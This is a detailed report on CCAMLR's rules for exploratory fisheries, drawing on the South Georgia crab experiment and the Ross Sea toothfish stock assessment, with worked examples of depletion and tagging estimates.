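One weakness is that the catch limit depends on how precise the plan requires the data to be. Halving the error quadruples the catch, so a member that wants more fish has a reason to argue for more precise data. Paragraph 4 sets no ceiling on what the plan may ask for, so the Scientific Committee has to resist requests for unnecessary precision. The Namibian working group made the same argument more honestly in its point about light fishing.

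The other weakness is that a catch no larger than the scientists need can still be too large for the stock. Taking 50 tonnes would hardly affect a stock of 10,000 tonnes, but it would remove a quarter of a stock of 200 tonnes. Only the word "precautionary" protects the smaller stock, and the paragraph doesn't say how to apply it when the stock's size is unknown. Scientists would probably need at least a rough lower bound on the stock's size to be confident in the limit.

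Paragraph 4 makes no allowance for the company if the voyage costs more than 50 tonnes of squid will earn. The word "substantially" lets the Commission set a limit slightly above the scientific minimum, but the company has no right to a catch several times higher, even if the fishery can't cover its costs with less. In that case, someone else would have to pay for the research, or the squid would not be studied.

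Where the vessels fish matters as much as how much they catch. Crews free to choose would go to the densest schools and produce biased catch rates like those that misled Namibia. The data collection plan can instead direct some of the fishing to places where the company expects to find little. A small haul from one of these places is often more useful to the scientists than another full one from a known ground, because it shows where the stock ends.

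### The ban for missing data

Paragraph 13(vi) gives members a strong reason to report. A member that has not submitted the data required by the plan for the most recent season in which fishing took place may not continue in that exploratory fishery until it has submitted them and the Scientific Committee has had an opportunity to review them.

The ban applies to the member state, so missing records from one squid vessel could keep every vessel under the same flag out of the squid fishery. Other members can keep fishing there, and the state's vessels can still fish elsewhere in the Southern Ocean. A state can't avoid the ban by skipping a season, because the rule applies to data from the last season with fishing. The Scientific Committee normally meets once a year, so data that arrive a few weeks late may keep the company out of the fishery for a whole season.

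The ban needs no new decision, because members have already agreed to it and it applies as soon as the data are overdue. A catch limit, by contrast, needs consensus in the Commission, so a member can block it by objecting. The member at fault cannot simply veto the ban, though it could claim that no data are missing, and its own government still has to keep the vessels away.

Namibia offered companies preferential rights, but this failed to make them explore. CCAMLR instead makes access depend on supplying data. This should work well as long as a company wants to return the next year. If squid are scarce and the company has already decided to leave, the threat of a ban gives it no reason to supply data, even though data on a failed fishery are just as useful to science.

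The wording also covers missing data better than bad data. The Scientific Committee must have a chance to review the data, but paragraph 13(vi) doesn't require the committee to approve it. A member that submits careless or invented figures on time has arguably met the condition. The observers provide some protection against this, and the Commission can refuse to renew the fishery, but that again requires the members to agree.

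Measure 21-01 has no such ban for a new fishery. Its only penalty is that the fishery may count as new for longer, which would matter little to a company that wanted to fish for just one season.

### Leaving exploratory status

Under paragraph 1(ii) of 21-02, a fishery stays exploratory until there is sufficient information for three purposes:

- Scientists can evaluate the distribution, abundance and demography of the target species, and so estimate the fishery's potential yield.
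- They can review the fishery's potential impacts on dependent and related species.
- The Scientific Committee can advise the Commission on appropriate catch levels, and on effort and gear where appropriate.

These exit conditions follow Article II closely. The yield estimate relates to the duty to keep the harvested population productive, and the review of other species to the duty to maintain ecological relationships. The conditions are also broader than the one in Article 6(6), which mentions only the fished stocks. For the squid fishery, a good estimate of how many squid the fleet can take would not be enough if nobody had studied how many the albatrosses and seals need.

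The ecological condition will usually take longest to meet. Many squid live for about a year, so the stock's response to fishing could appear within a few seasons. But albatrosses live for decades, and a shortage of food might first reduce the number of chicks they raise, and the number of adults only years later. The data collection plan should, where appropriate, evaluate how long each population takes to respond to fishing, so that the Commission has some idea of when to expect an answer.

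The condition about advice is harder to interpret, because the Scientific Committee already advises on catch limits while fisheries are exploratory. In October 2025, for instance, the Commission endorsed its advice for several exploratory toothfish fisheries. If any advice were enough, this condition would be met almost from the start. It makes sense only if the advice must be based on the yield estimate and the ecological review, and then it adds little to them beyond the choice of effort levels and gear.

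All the conditions concern what scientists know, and none requires a finding that the fishery is harmless or productive. If good data showed that the subarea could support only a tiny squid catch, the fishery would still have met its exit conditions and might close. Besides new and exploratory fisheries, the UK government's *Guidance on CCAMLR Fisheries* lists "established", "closed" and "lapsed" ones, so commercial expansion is only one possible result.

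Paragraph 1(ii) doesn't say who judges whether the information is sufficient. The Scientific Committee is the obvious choice, since two of the conditions are scientific and the other concerns its own advice. But it only advises the Commission, where any member can block a change of status by objecting. Members may have good reason to object, because 21-02's observer requirement, limit based on data needs and ban for missing data no longer apply once a fishery stops being exploratory. The Commission would have to write equivalent rules into the fishery's own measure, and a cautious member might prefer to keep the existing ones.

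Measure 21-02 has no deadline either, so a fishery can remain exploratory for decades, as the one for Ross Sea toothfish has. The measure also does not require the Commission to close a fishery that returns very little information year after year. Caddell reports concerns that this has happened, but he also points out that such fishing produces data that would not otherwise exist, and that legal vessels may deter illegal ones.

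A fixed date for leaving exploratory status would be dangerous, because it would let a fishery expand whether or not anyone understood it. It would also suit some species much better than others. Five years covers several generations of squid but less than a quarter of the time orange roughy off Namibia take to start breeding. It would be less risky to set a date by which the Commission had to review progress and either change the data collection plan or stop the fishing. The Commission could take that date from the plan's evaluation of response times, but 21-02 sets no consequence for missing it.

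### Waters outside the rules

Neither 21-01 nor 21-02 applies in the waters adjacent to the Kerguelen and Crozet Islands, which France administers, or the Prince Edward Islands, which belong to South Africa. If the squid company wanted to fish there, the national government would decide whether to require a notification, an observer or a limit based on the need for data. It might well be just as careful as the two measures are elsewhere.

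These boundaries follow the islands and may not match the range of a stock. If one squid stock lived on both sides of an exempted area's boundary, the Commission could set a very small limit on one side while the national government allowed a much larger catch on the other. The scientists would then have to include both catches in their assessment, even though their data collection plan covered only one.

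The footnotes do not exempt Australia's Heard Island and McDonald Islands. Australia told the 2025 meeting that any fishing or fisheries research in its zone around the islands needs its prior approval, so a new fishery there would have to satisfy both CCAMLR and the Australian authorities.

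## The South Georgia crab fishery, run as an experiment

Under Measure 21-02, a data collection plan can direct vessels to particular places. In the 1990s CCAMLR went much further with the crab fishery around South Georgia, an island in the South Atlantic. It required every vessel to carry out the same experiment, with set amounts of fishing in set places, and let vessels keep the catch.

The United States gave notice of the fishery in 1991, and one vessel fished for crabs in Subarea 48.3, the waters around South Georgia, from July to November 1992. The Commission then asked its scientists for a long-term management plan. They met in California in April 1993 to work on it, and CCAMLR's *Report of the Workshop on the Management of the Antarctic Crab Fishery* (1993) records their discussions.

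### Limits that did not need a stock estimate

The fishery targeted *Paralomis spinosissima*, a relative of the king crab. Scientists knew roughly at what size it matured and how many eggs it carried, but they had no reliable estimate of the stock. Nobody can tell a crab's age directly, because crabs grow by moulting and some do not moult every year. In some areas, a very high proportion of the crabs carried a parasite that sterilises them.

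CCAMLR's *Schedule of Conservation Measures in Force 1993/94 Season* (1993) set a catch limit of 1,600 tonnes and allowed each member one vessel. Crews could use only pots, which are baited traps, and could keep only large males, which for *P. spinosissima* meant those with a shell at least 102 mm wide. They had to release all females and smaller males unharmed.

The workshop expected the size rule to give males at least one year to mate before fishers could keep them. It argued that the catch limit didn't need to be precise, because the size and sex rules should protect breeding for a while even if the catch was too high to sustain. These rules gave the crabs some protection that did not depend on a stock estimate, unlike Namibia's catch limit for orange roughy. The workshop still wanted more research on whether females would find enough mates.

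### The three phases

The experimental harvest regime covered the 1993/94 to 1995/96 seasons. It measured effort in pot hours, so one pot left in the water for ten hours counted as ten pot hours.

| Phase | When | Where | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start of the vessel's first season | Twelve blocks around the island, each 0.5° of latitude by 1° of longitude | 200,000 pot hours, with at most 30,000 in any block |
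| 2 | Start of its second season | Three separate squares of about 26 square nautical miles (90 square kilometres) | Until catch per pot fell to 25% of its initial level, then 7,500 more pot hours, with at most 50,000 in any square |
| 3 | Last week of its second season | The same three squares | 10,000 to 15,000 pot hours in each square |

Phase 1 was meant to show how the density of crabs varied around the island. The ceiling of 30,000 pot hours meant a vessel had to fish in at least seven blocks, however good the catch was in the first. Phase 2 tested whether scientists could estimate the number of crabs in a small area by fishing it down, and Phase 3 would have shown how quickly crabs returned.

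A vessel could fish normally between phases, and once it had completed all three, it never had to do experimental fishing again. The crabs it caught during the experiment counted against the 1,600 tonnes. Vessels could not share the work, so each new entrant would have had to repeat the whole experiment. This would have given scientists several sets of results to compare and kept later entrants from leaving the work to the first vessel, but scientists would have learned much less from the fifth survey of the same twelve blocks than from the first.

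Pot hours were a poor measure of how much a vessel had sampled. After a day or so, a pot catches few more crabs, but the hours keep counting. One string of 40 pots left in the water for 305 hours, the longest soak on record in this fishery, would count for 12,200 pot hours, or 6% of Phase 1, but yield only one sample from one place. A minimum number of strings in each block would have been harder to meet with long soaks.

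The workshop could not agree on how much detail vessels should report. Its American convener, Holt, considered the exact position and depth of each haul confidential, because there was only one vessel in the fishery. Beddington, from the United Kingdom, wanted the data for every haul, because nobody could judge which details were safe to leave out without seeing them first. For Phases 2 and 3, the Commission required the catch and effort for each haul but let the vessel report its position as a numbered square.

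### Estimating abundance by depletion

Suppose a closed area holds an unknown number of crabs, and a vessel hauls 100 pots there every day.

| Day | Crabs already removed | Catch per pot | Day's catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 9 | 900 |
| 3 | 1,900 | 8.1 | 810 |
| 4 | 2,710 | 7.3 | 729 |

Removing the first 1,000 crabs lowered the catch per pot by a tenth, so those crabs were probably a tenth of the total, and the area held about 10,000. In general, if each pot catches a fixed share q of the crabs present, then

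U = q(N − K)

where U is the catch per pot, N the original number of crabs, and K the number already removed. Plotting U against K gives a straight line, and the line reaches zero where K equals N. In the example, the catch per pot falls by 1 for every 1,000 crabs removed and would reach zero at 10,000.

The method overestimates the stock if crabs walk into the area or the crew gets better at catching them. If 500 crabs arrived after the first day, the second day's catch would be 9.5 per pot, and the same calculation would give 20,000 crabs. If 1,000 arrived, the catch wouldn't fall at all, and the method would give no estimate. Overestimating the stock could lead managers to set the catch limit too high.

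Ordinary fishing rarely produces such data, because a captain whose catches fall usually moves elsewhere. For this reason, some workshop participants doubted that a lone vessel would ever deplete an area. Phase 2 therefore required the vessel to stay in the area.

### The voyage of the *American Champion*

Only one vessel, the *American Champion*, entered the experiment in its original form, near the end of the 1994/95 season. *Preliminary Analyses of Data Collected During Experimental Phases* (Watters, 1997) reported the results. The vessel carried about 550 pots and two or three scientific observers, and it completed Phase 1 between 31 August and 29 September 1995. Its second season, 1995/96, began when CCAMLR's annual meeting ended in early November, so it could start Phase 2 on 2 November, about a month after finishing Phase 1.

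In Phase 1 the crew hauled 97 strings, usually of 40 pots each, across all twelve blocks. They set 53 in the four northern blocks and only one each in two others. The average catch ranged from 28.4 large males per pot in the north-western block to 0.3 in a block off the east coast. Catches were best at depths of about 180 to 550 metres.

Watters concluded that nobody should estimate the whole stock by multiplying a local density by the area of seabed at the right depth, because density also depended on location. Namibia's working group had made a similar mistake with orange roughy. A month of spread-out fishing was enough to rule out this method for the crabs.

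Phase 2 was less successful. The crew hauled 79 strings in three squares off the north-western tip of the island, spending about a week in each. In two squares, catch per pot rose slightly as they removed crabs. In the third, it fell by about 9 for every 10,000 crabs removed, but a slope that steep would appear about once in 18 times even if fishing had no effect. Watters therefore did not estimate abundance from any of the squares.

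He thought three explanations likely: the catches were too small to make a difference, they varied too much from haul to haul, or crabs were moving in and out. The observers had tagged about 6,000 crabs, and the crew caught four of them again, which had moved minimum distances of 1.1 to 9 nautical miles. The fastest had averaged 0.25 miles a day, or 1.75 miles a week. At that speed, a crab heading for the nearest edge could leave a square of about 6 miles by 4.4 within a week from most places inside it.

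The catches were probably small enough to stop the method from working even if no crab had moved. A CCAMLR working group had estimated in 1992 that the grounds held about 17 tonnes of crab per square nautical mile, and Watters's lowest estimate from the tags was 16. At 17 tonnes per square nautical mile, one of the experiment's squares would have held about 440 tonnes. In the square where the vessel fished hardest, it hauled 35 strings and caught roughly 45 tonnes, about a tenth of the crab there. This should have lowered the catch from about 35 crabs per pot to 32, a drop that would have been hard to detect because successive hauls sometimes differed by more than 50 crabs per pot.

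To reach the 25% level set for Phase 2, the vessel would have needed to remove about 330 tonnes from the square. With 30-hour soaks, 50,000 pot hours allow fewer than 1,700 pot hauls, so each haul would have needed to bring up about 200 kg, or nearly 250 crabs. The best string in Phase 1 averaged 54 crabs per pot. The scientists could have made much the same calculation in 1993, though they had reason to distrust the 1992 estimate. That estimate depended on the area a baited pot fishes, and the workshop did not recommend such estimates unless someone measured that area directly.

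### What scientists concluded

Watters judged the regime generally successful. Phase 1 had met its aim, and Phase 2 had shown that depletion was not a suitable way to estimate local numbers of this crab. He added that the method might still work over larger areas with larger catches, which nobody had tried. He suggested that CCAMLR reconsider Phase 2 and think about a large tagging study, although this could be expensive and crews would need training to spot the tags.

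His verdict is fair if the purpose was to test a method. But managers also needed to know how many crabs there were, and the experiment did not give them a reliable figure. The fishery was therefore hardly closer to meeting the conditions for leaving exploratory status.

CCAMLR soon changed the design. Its *Experimental Harvest Regime for the Crab Fishery in Statistical Subarea 48.3*, which covered 1996/97 and 1997/98, kept Phase 1 and the 1,600-tonne limit but dropped the depletion squares. The second season would instead include about a month of experimental fishing, which scientists would design only if a vessel started Phase 1. The rules now also required an observer on every vessel. The Commission kept renewing the regime, and CCAMLR lists a version for the 2007/08 season.

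### Why the vessel left

The *American Champion* fished normally for about ten weeks after Phase 2, then left at the end of January 1996 to catch toothfish in the same subarea. Watters reported in 1997 that it had not returned to the crab fishery. He doesn't say why it switched, but the owners probably expected to earn more from toothfish.

The vessel never carried out Phase 3. The 1993 rules required a captain who decided to leave to begin this phase about a week beforehand, but set no penalty for skipping it. The omission did little harm to the research, because Phase 3 was supposed to measure recovery from a depletion that had not occurred.

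### The cost to a participant

The experiment took 49 days of the vessel's five months in the fishery. The crew still fished on those days and could keep the large males, so they lost only the difference between what they caught and what they could have caught elsewhere.

Watters's figures allow a rough estimate of the catch lost in Phase 1. The strings averaged about 10 large males per pot, or some 32 tonnes in all at 0.8 kg per crab. If every string had done as well as those in the north-western block, the vessel would have caught about 88 tonnes. The difference of 56 tonnes probably overstates the loss, because the crew did not know in advance where the best ground was and would have had to spend some time exploring poor grounds anyway. They began in the south and worked north, and later chose their Phase 2 squares in the block where Phase 1 catches had been highest.

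The crew lost little catch in Phase 2, because the squares were on good ground and two of them showed no decline. If the method had worked, they would have had to stay on each square until the catch rate had fallen by three-quarters. Participants in a depletion experiment therefore lose the most catch when it succeeds.

Crab vessels also had more reporting to do. The National Marine Fisheries Service, which issued the rules for American vessels, estimated in *Antarctic Marine Living Resources Convention Act of 1984* (1994) that reporting would take a crab harvester 37 hours a year and a finfish harvester 7. The extra 30 hours probably would not deter a company from fishing in the Southern Ocean.

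It is difficult to say whether the experiment as a whole deterred anyone. Nobody entered in its first season or for most of its second, which suggests that it might have. But only one vessel had fished for crabs before the experiment, so there may have been little interest to discourage. The *American Champion* also left after completing the two long phases, when about one more week would have freed it from experimental fishing for good. That would have been an odd time to leave if the experiment had been the main problem. The company more likely found that crabs paid less than toothfish even without the experiment.

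This doesn't show how companies that stayed away weighed the cost. The 1996 revision may have made their decision harder, because a company could no longer know the full plan of the experiment before entering. It knew that the second season would include about a month of experimental fishing, but not where its vessel would have to fish or how much it could expect to catch.

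## Ross Sea toothfish: from exploratory fishing to a stock assessment

The exploratory fishery for Antarctic toothfish in the Ross Sea, south of New Zealand, attracted 23 vessels in the 2023/24 season, compared with one in the South Georgia crab experiment. It has supplied enough data for scientists to estimate the size of the stock. Crews catch the fish on longlines, which carry baited hooks along the seabed, mostly at depths of 800 to 1,800 metres. The fishery covers Subarea 88.1 and two small areas beside it. CCAMLR still classes it as exploratory, nearly thirty years after the first vessel arrived.

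### How the fishery grew

The figures below come from CCAMLR's 2024 report on the fishery. They include a small catch of Patagonian toothfish, a related species.

| Season | Vessels | Catch limit (tonnes) | Reported catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996/97 | 1 | 1,980 | 0 |
| 1997/98 | 1 | 1,510 | 42 |
| 2000/01 | 7 | 2,064 | 623 |
| 2002/03 | 9 | 3,760 | 1,795 |
| 2003/04 | 21 | 3,250 | 2,190 |
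| 2004/05 | 10 | 3,250 | 3,217 |
| 2009/10 | 12 | 2,850 | 2,868 |
| 2014/15 | 14 | 2,844 | 2,361 |
| 2019/20 | 19 | 3,140 | 2,972 |
| 2022/23 | 17 | 3,495 | 3,362 |
| 2023/24 | 23 | 3,499 | 3,288 |

The total for 2014/15 leaves out 473 tonnes from vessels whose records CCAMLR does not trust.

The catch limit did little to restrain the fleet in the early years. In 2002/03, when the limit was the highest in the fishery's history, nine vessels caught less than half of it. Sea ice and inexperience probably held the catch down more. Since 2004/05 the fleet has usually caught most of the limit, and the season now typically lasts only six to nine weeks.

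CCAMLR has also changed where vessels may fish. From 2006 to 2016 it closed areas on both sides of the central Ross Sea to keep the fleet inside an experimental area. In 2009 it closed another area to protect a route along which toothfish probably migrate. A marine protected area, the largest on the high seas at the time, came into force in December 2017 and closed much of the continental shelf to commercial fishing.

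The catch limit for 2025/26 is 3,278 tonnes. CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 41-09* (2025) allots 2,163 tonnes to the open waters south of 70°S, 623 tonnes to the open waters north of it, 428 tonnes to a Special Research Zone inside the protected area, and 64 tonnes to a scientific survey.

These smaller limits can be hard to enforce when many vessels compete for them. Before the 2024/25 season, some vessels entered the region up to 46 days early. Once fishing began, the fleet caught fish so quickly in the northern area that CCAMLR closed it after four days, when the catch was already 54% over the area's limit. Managers took the excess into account when they closed the southern area, so the fleet stayed within the overall limit, as CCAMLR's Scientific Committee noted.

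Measure 41-09 caps the catch but not the number of vessels, although Article 6(6) of the Fish Stocks Agreement names both kinds of limit. CCAMLR's *Report of the Working Group on Fish Stock Assessment* (2025) warns that more vessels would make catch overruns more likely. It adds that they could reduce the quality of the scientific data, because crews would compete harder in a shorter season.

### Estimating the stock with tags

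Catch rates are a poor guide to abundance in the Ross Sea, as they were off Namibia. In 2006 CCAMLR concluded that catch per unit of effort did not appear to track the number of toothfish. Catch rates depended on where vessels fished and how much experience their crews had gained.

Scientists therefore rely mainly on tags. Since 2004 every vessel has had to tag and release at least one toothfish for each tonne it catches. The rate is now three per tonne in the Special Research Zone. If the fleet takes its full commercial limit in 2025/26, it will have to release at least 4,070 tagged fish. Nearly a third of them will come from that zone, which has 13% of the catch limit.

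The basic calculation assumes that tagged fish mix evenly with the rest. Their share of the catch should then equal their share of the stock, so

N = M × C / R

where N is the number of fish in the stock, M the number of tagged fish alive, C the number of fish that crews examine, and R the number of tags they find. With 3,000 tagged fish alive, 100,000 fish examined and 30 tags found, the stock is about 10 million fish.

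Now suppose that 1,200 of the tagged fish had died unnoticed, perhaps from hook wounds. Only 1,800 were left to catch, so the same 30 tags imply a stock of 6 million, and the first estimate was two-thirds too high. Tags that fall off or that a tired crew overlooks also make the stock look larger than it is. Managers who ignored these errors would allow too much fishing.

Because crews find only 30 tags, chance also makes the estimate of 10 million uncertain, with a range of roughly 7 to 15 million. The true figure of 6 million falls below this range, which doesn't account for the tagged fish that died. Finding ten times as many tags would make the range much narrower, but it would still be too high.

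The Ross Sea programme has far more data than this example. By 2024 vessels had released 74,375 tagged Antarctic toothfish and recaptured 4,701 of them, so chance accounts for a fairly small part of the error. To deal with the other errors, scientists compare each vessel with others that fished in the same place and season. They look at how often other crews catch the fish it tagged and how many tags its own crew finds. Averaged over the fleet, tagging has been about 65% effective and tag detection about 85%, and both have generally been falling.

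In the example, these rates would leave 1,950 useful tagged fish and raise the number of tags in the catch from 30 to about 35, so the estimate would fall from 10 million to 5.5 million. Scientists include these corrections in the Ross Sea assessment, so the official estimate should be off by much less than this. But comparing vessels cannot detect a loss that affects them all equally, such as tagged fish dying at the same rate whichever crew released them.

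To encourage crews to look for tags, COLTO, an association of toothfish companies, sponsors an annual prize draw for tags that crews return from new and exploratory fisheries. The prize pool is A$1,000. Crews in the Ross Sea alone found 397 tags in 2023/24, so a pool of that size comes to less than A$3 a tag.

Where the fleet fishes can cause an error in the opposite direction. If vessels keep returning to the grounds where they released tagged fish, and the fish have not moved far, crews will find many tags and the stock will look too small. Recaptures in the Ross Sea rose from 189 in 2016/17 to 397 in 2023/24. The explanation in CCAMLR's report, that the protected area concentrated fishing on the continental slope, is more likely than a collapse of the stock, which someone might infer from the simple formula alone.

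### Tagging the right sizes

Crews have an incentive to tag small toothfish, which are easier to lift aboard and release in good condition, and cost the company less to release than large ones. But if most tagged fish are small and later catches are mostly large fish, crews will recover few tags.

Suppose a stock of 10 million fish is half small and half large. Crews tag 2,400 small fish and 600 large ones, then examine 20,000 small fish and 80,000 large ones. They would expect to find about 19 tags, and the simple formula would put the stock at nearly 16 million. A model that tracks fish by age or size can correct for some of this error, but there would be few tags for estimating the number of large fish.

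CCAMLR measures the match with a tag-overlap statistic. Scientists sort the fish into length classes and calculate

overlap = 100 × (1 − ½ Σ |Pt − Pc|)

where Pt is the proportion of a vessel's tagged fish in a length class, Pc is the proportion of its catch in that class, and Σ means adding up the differences over all the classes. If a vessel's catch is 20% small, 50% medium and 30% large, and its tagged fish are 50% small, 40% medium and 10% large, the overlap is 70%.

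CCAMLR first required an overlap of 50% in 2010/11 and raised this to 60% a year later. The rule seems to have worked quickly. Across the whole Ross Sea fleet, overlap rose from 70.6% in 2009/10 to 88.3% in 2010/11, and it has stayed above 83% since.

Some vessels do much worse. The Spanish longliner *Tronio* had an overlap below 80% in 11 of the 15 seasons to 2023/24. Across all of CCAMLR's exploratory fisheries in 2025, 15 of the 80 overlap results were between 60% and 80%. The working group asked members why their vessels had not reached 80%. Some members did not reply, and many of those who did gave too little detail to explain the problem.

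In October 2026 members considered raising the requirement from 60% to 80% but did not reach consensus. According to Fishnews' *Россия отстаивала свои интересы на сессии АНТКОМ*, Russia argued that any change needed a scientific justification and wanted an analysis that combined overlap with the rates at which vessels release and recapture tagged fish. Newsinfo's *Криль оказался между сетями и запретами* says outright that Russia blocked the proposal. Fishnews took its account from Russia's fisheries institute, and Newsinfo seems to have used the same material, so neither is an independent report of the meeting.

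Russia's scientific point is reasonable, because overlap measures only one part of good tagging. A crew can match the sizes of tagged fish to the catch perfectly and still release fish that soon die. A high tagging rate doesn't ensure high overlap, either. In 2023/24 the *Tronio* tagged 3.2 fish per tonne, more than twice the fleet average, but its overlap was only 67.4%.

This is a weak reason to keep the lower standard, though. Most vessels already exceed 80%, and the jump in 2010/11 suggests that the others could improve within a season. Under the precautionary approach, states should not wait for a fuller analysis when a measure that takes little effort would probably improve the data. A better reason to wait would be evidence that more tagged fish die under a higher overlap requirement, because crews would have to handle more large ones, but neither news report mentions any.

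### From assessment to catch limit

Every two years, scientists combine the tag data with catches, ages and survey results in a single model. *Assessment models for Antarctic toothfish (Dissostichus mawsoni) in the Ross Sea region* (Dunn and Devine, 2024) updated it with data up to the 2023/24 season. The model tracks males and females of each age separately. It estimates how many young fish joined the stock each year, how many died, and how many the fleet caught.

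Information on young fish comes mainly from a separate survey of the southern Ross Sea shelf, which New Zealand began in 2012. It samples toothfish under 110 cm, most of which have yet to enter the main fishery. Mormede, Mori and Lyon (2025) reported that the 2025 survey found signs of strong recruitment, meaning that many young fish were on their way into the fishery. The 2024 survey completed only 12 stations in its core area, because the sea froze after an unusually long commercial season and because a large catch of basket stars triggered a rule that protects seabed habitats.

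The 2024 assessment estimated that the spawning stock, the total weight of mature fish, was 77,920 tonnes before fishing began (95% interval 72,060 to 84,690). It estimated that the stock had since fallen to 65.2% of that level (interval 62.3 to 68.1%), or about 50,800 tonnes. The fleet had landed more than 64,000 tonnes of Antarctic toothfish by then, but the spawning stock had fallen by only about 27,000 tonnes, largely because young fish had grown and replaced much of the catch.

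CCAMLR's decision rules turn such an assessment into a catch limit. Scientists choose a yearly catch and simulate the next 35 years many times, with recruitment varying at random. They repeat this for different catches to find the largest one that passes both of these tests:

- The chance that the spawning stock ever falls below 20% of its unfished level during the 35 years is no more than 10%.
- The median spawning stock at the end of the 35 years is at least 50% of its unfished level.

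The first test guards against a collapse, and the second sets the long-term target. If the first allowed 4,500 tonnes a year and the second 3,300, the catch limit would be the lower figure, 3,300 tonnes. In the 2024 assessment, the 50% target was the stricter test and determined the limit.

Because of this target, CCAMLR plans for the stock to keep shrinking, from about 50,800 tonnes towards 39,000. Scientists start a new 35-year projection at each assessment, so the date for reaching the target keeps moving back and the stock should approach it slowly. The catch limit for 2025/26 is about 6.5% of the estimated spawning stock.

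Namibia had the same target, but its plan relied on commercial catch records alone. CCAMLR has two decades of tagging data, a survey of young fish and a rule for how much risk to accept. To be cautious when the evidence on recruitment is mixed, scientists propose using average recruitment over the last ten years in their projections if it is lower than the long-term average. This may help explain why the catch limit is now 6% below the 2023/24 limit.

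CCAMLR is more cautious where scientists know less. For Antarctic toothfish near the South Sandwich Islands, scientists built a model but had to borrow most of its parameters from other stocks. Under the decision rules, that model would have allowed vessels to take 12 to 15% of the fish available to them each year. The scientists recommended staying with a simpler rule, which sets the catch at 3.8% of the biomass estimated from tags. That estimate was 846 tonnes, which gave a limit of 32 tonnes.

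The Ross Sea intervals are narrow, but they cover only the uncertainty that remains if the model's assumptions are right. If every vessel's tagged fish suffered a further 10% loss that the model leaves out, accounting for it in the simple formula would cut the estimate of the unfished stock to about 70,100 tonnes, which is below the bottom of the interval. The full model also uses other data, so its estimate might not change by exactly the same amount. In 2024 the working group planned more research on how the location of tagging affects the assessment and on how well the decision rules perform.

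### Whether enough is known

Critics argue that the fishery expanded before scientists had basic knowledge of how toothfish reproduce, which animals depend on them, and how fishing affects the ecosystem. Defenders answer that few fisheries this remote have such a good stock assessment, and that most of the data exist only because vessels fish there.

The early history partly supports the critics. CCAMLR set its highest catch limit, 3,760 tonnes, for 2002/03, a year before it required vessels to tag one fish per tonne. The next season, 21 vessels took part. The rules for exploratory fisheries tie the limit to the need for data, and it is hard to see why scientists needed 3,760 tonnes before tagging was compulsory.

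The early expansion did little damage, but nobody could have known that at the time. Vessels reported catching about 4,900 tonnes in total up to 2002/03, roughly 6% of the unfished spawning stock. If the stock had been a tenth as large, the same catch would have been more than half of it. The outcome was good partly because ice made fishing difficult.

Reproduction is still poorly understood. CCAMLR's 2024 report includes a table on whether climate change might be affecting the stock. It lists changes over time in "locations of spawning and site fidelity" as "not known", along with changes in natural deaths, whether or not predators cause them. Two winter expeditions have studied when and where toothfish spawn, but sample sizes in this field can be tiny. A recent study of toothfish in neighbouring Subarea 88.2 used 25 females and 21 males to estimate the age at which they mature.

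This matters because the decision rules assume that a spawning stock at half its original size will still produce enough young. The report states that recent recruitment is consistent with that assumption, but that the record is too short to show whether the relationship between spawning stock and recruitment has changed. The defenders' best answer is the shelf survey, which should detect a fall in recruitment years before those fish were old enough to spawn, so CCAMLR could lower the limit. The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, a group of conservation organisations, welcomed the scientific progress in 2025 but remained concerned about how climate change would affect recruitment.

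The critics have a stronger case on predators. Weddell seals and some killer whales eat toothfish, and CCAMLR plans to halve the toothfish spawning stock, whereas its rules for icefish, which many other animals eat, leave 75% of the projected unfished biomass. The lower target for toothfish makes sense if they are mainly predators themselves, but it is harder to defend if seals depend on them at certain times or places. An assessment of the toothfish stock can't determine whether seals do.

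Defenders point to the protected area, which closes much of the shelf and covers the main feeding areas of predators that breed on land. The shelf survey also monitors larger toothfish in two areas that matter to mammals. These measures probably help the animals that feed there, but the protected area did not reduce total fishing. The catch limit rose from 2,870 tonnes in the season before the protection took effect to 3,157 tonnes in the next, and vessels moved to the slope.

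Some of the evidence on by-catch, the animals that crews catch unintentionally, favours the defenders. Crews have reported only one dead seabird in the fishery's history, a giant petrel in 2014. A vessel that catches a tonne or more of any by-catch species in one haul must move at least five nautical miles away and not return for at least five days. In 2023/24 the fleet caught 156 tonnes of grenadiers, the main by-catch, against a limit of 494 tonnes.

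The grenadier limit has its own problems, though. Until 2011 scientists treated two species of grenadier as one, although one lives to at least 27 years and the other to more than 60. The grenadier biomass estimate that CCAMLR adopted in 2008 had a standard error half as large as the estimate itself. Scientists have since improved their methods, but commercial fishing had gone on for about 14 years before they found out which species the fleet was catching. The longer-lived species is also the toothfish's main prey on the slope, so fishing removes both the predator and its food.

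Vessels supply a lot of information. In 2023/24 observers examined 45,900 toothfish and 22,938 by-catch specimens, and collected 14,885 toothfish otoliths, the ear bones used to tell a fish's age. No research programme could easily pay for that much sampling in the Ross Sea. But only about 800 otoliths a year, all from New Zealand vessels, go into the annual age estimates. The data also come only from places where vessels fish, and CCAMLR acknowledges that changes in distribution elsewhere are unknown. Observers on longliners also can't count seal pups.

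The defenders are therefore convincing on the main stock, where an estimate of 65% leaves considerable room for error before it reaches 20%, but less so on the ecosystem, because most of their evidence is about toothfish and by-catch. Settling the dispute would require long records of predators in fished and unfished areas. The protected area could allow that comparison, and CCAMLR has a research plan for the area, but the results may take decades.

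### Why it is still exploratory

The fishery is widely thought to meet the data requirements for leaving exploratory status, because scientists can estimate its yield and advise on catch limits. The remaining doubt is whether it meets the condition that they can "review" its potential impacts on dependent and related species. Defenders of this view can say that CCAMLR's scientists have reviewed these impacts repeatedly. A critic might answer that a review is not sufficient if it leaves the effect on predators unknown.

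CCAMLR has no settled procedure for changing a fishery's category, even if everyone agreed on the science. In 2025, while discussing a different area, Subarea 88.3, the Scientific Committee noted that there was "not yet an agreed mechanism" for moving a fishery between categories. Some members had proposed a framework for toothfish fisheries, but the others had not accepted it.

CCAMLR has already adapted its general rules for exploratory toothfish fisheries to what it knows about the Ross Sea. Measure 41-09 exempts vessels there from the research hauls those rules prescribe, but requires every vessel to carry two scientific observers instead of one. VNIRO (2026), the Russian fisheries institute, reported that the longliner *Alpha Crux* carried two in the Ross Sea in 2025/26. The fishery has a full stock assessment but still has the data duties of an exploratory fishery.

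This combination is probably the main reason for members to keep the label. The data duties already apply, so members who value them do not have to renegotiate them unless the category changes. If it did, any member could demand weaker duties in return for its agreement. In 2026, members could not agree to tighten even one tagging standard that most vessels already meet.

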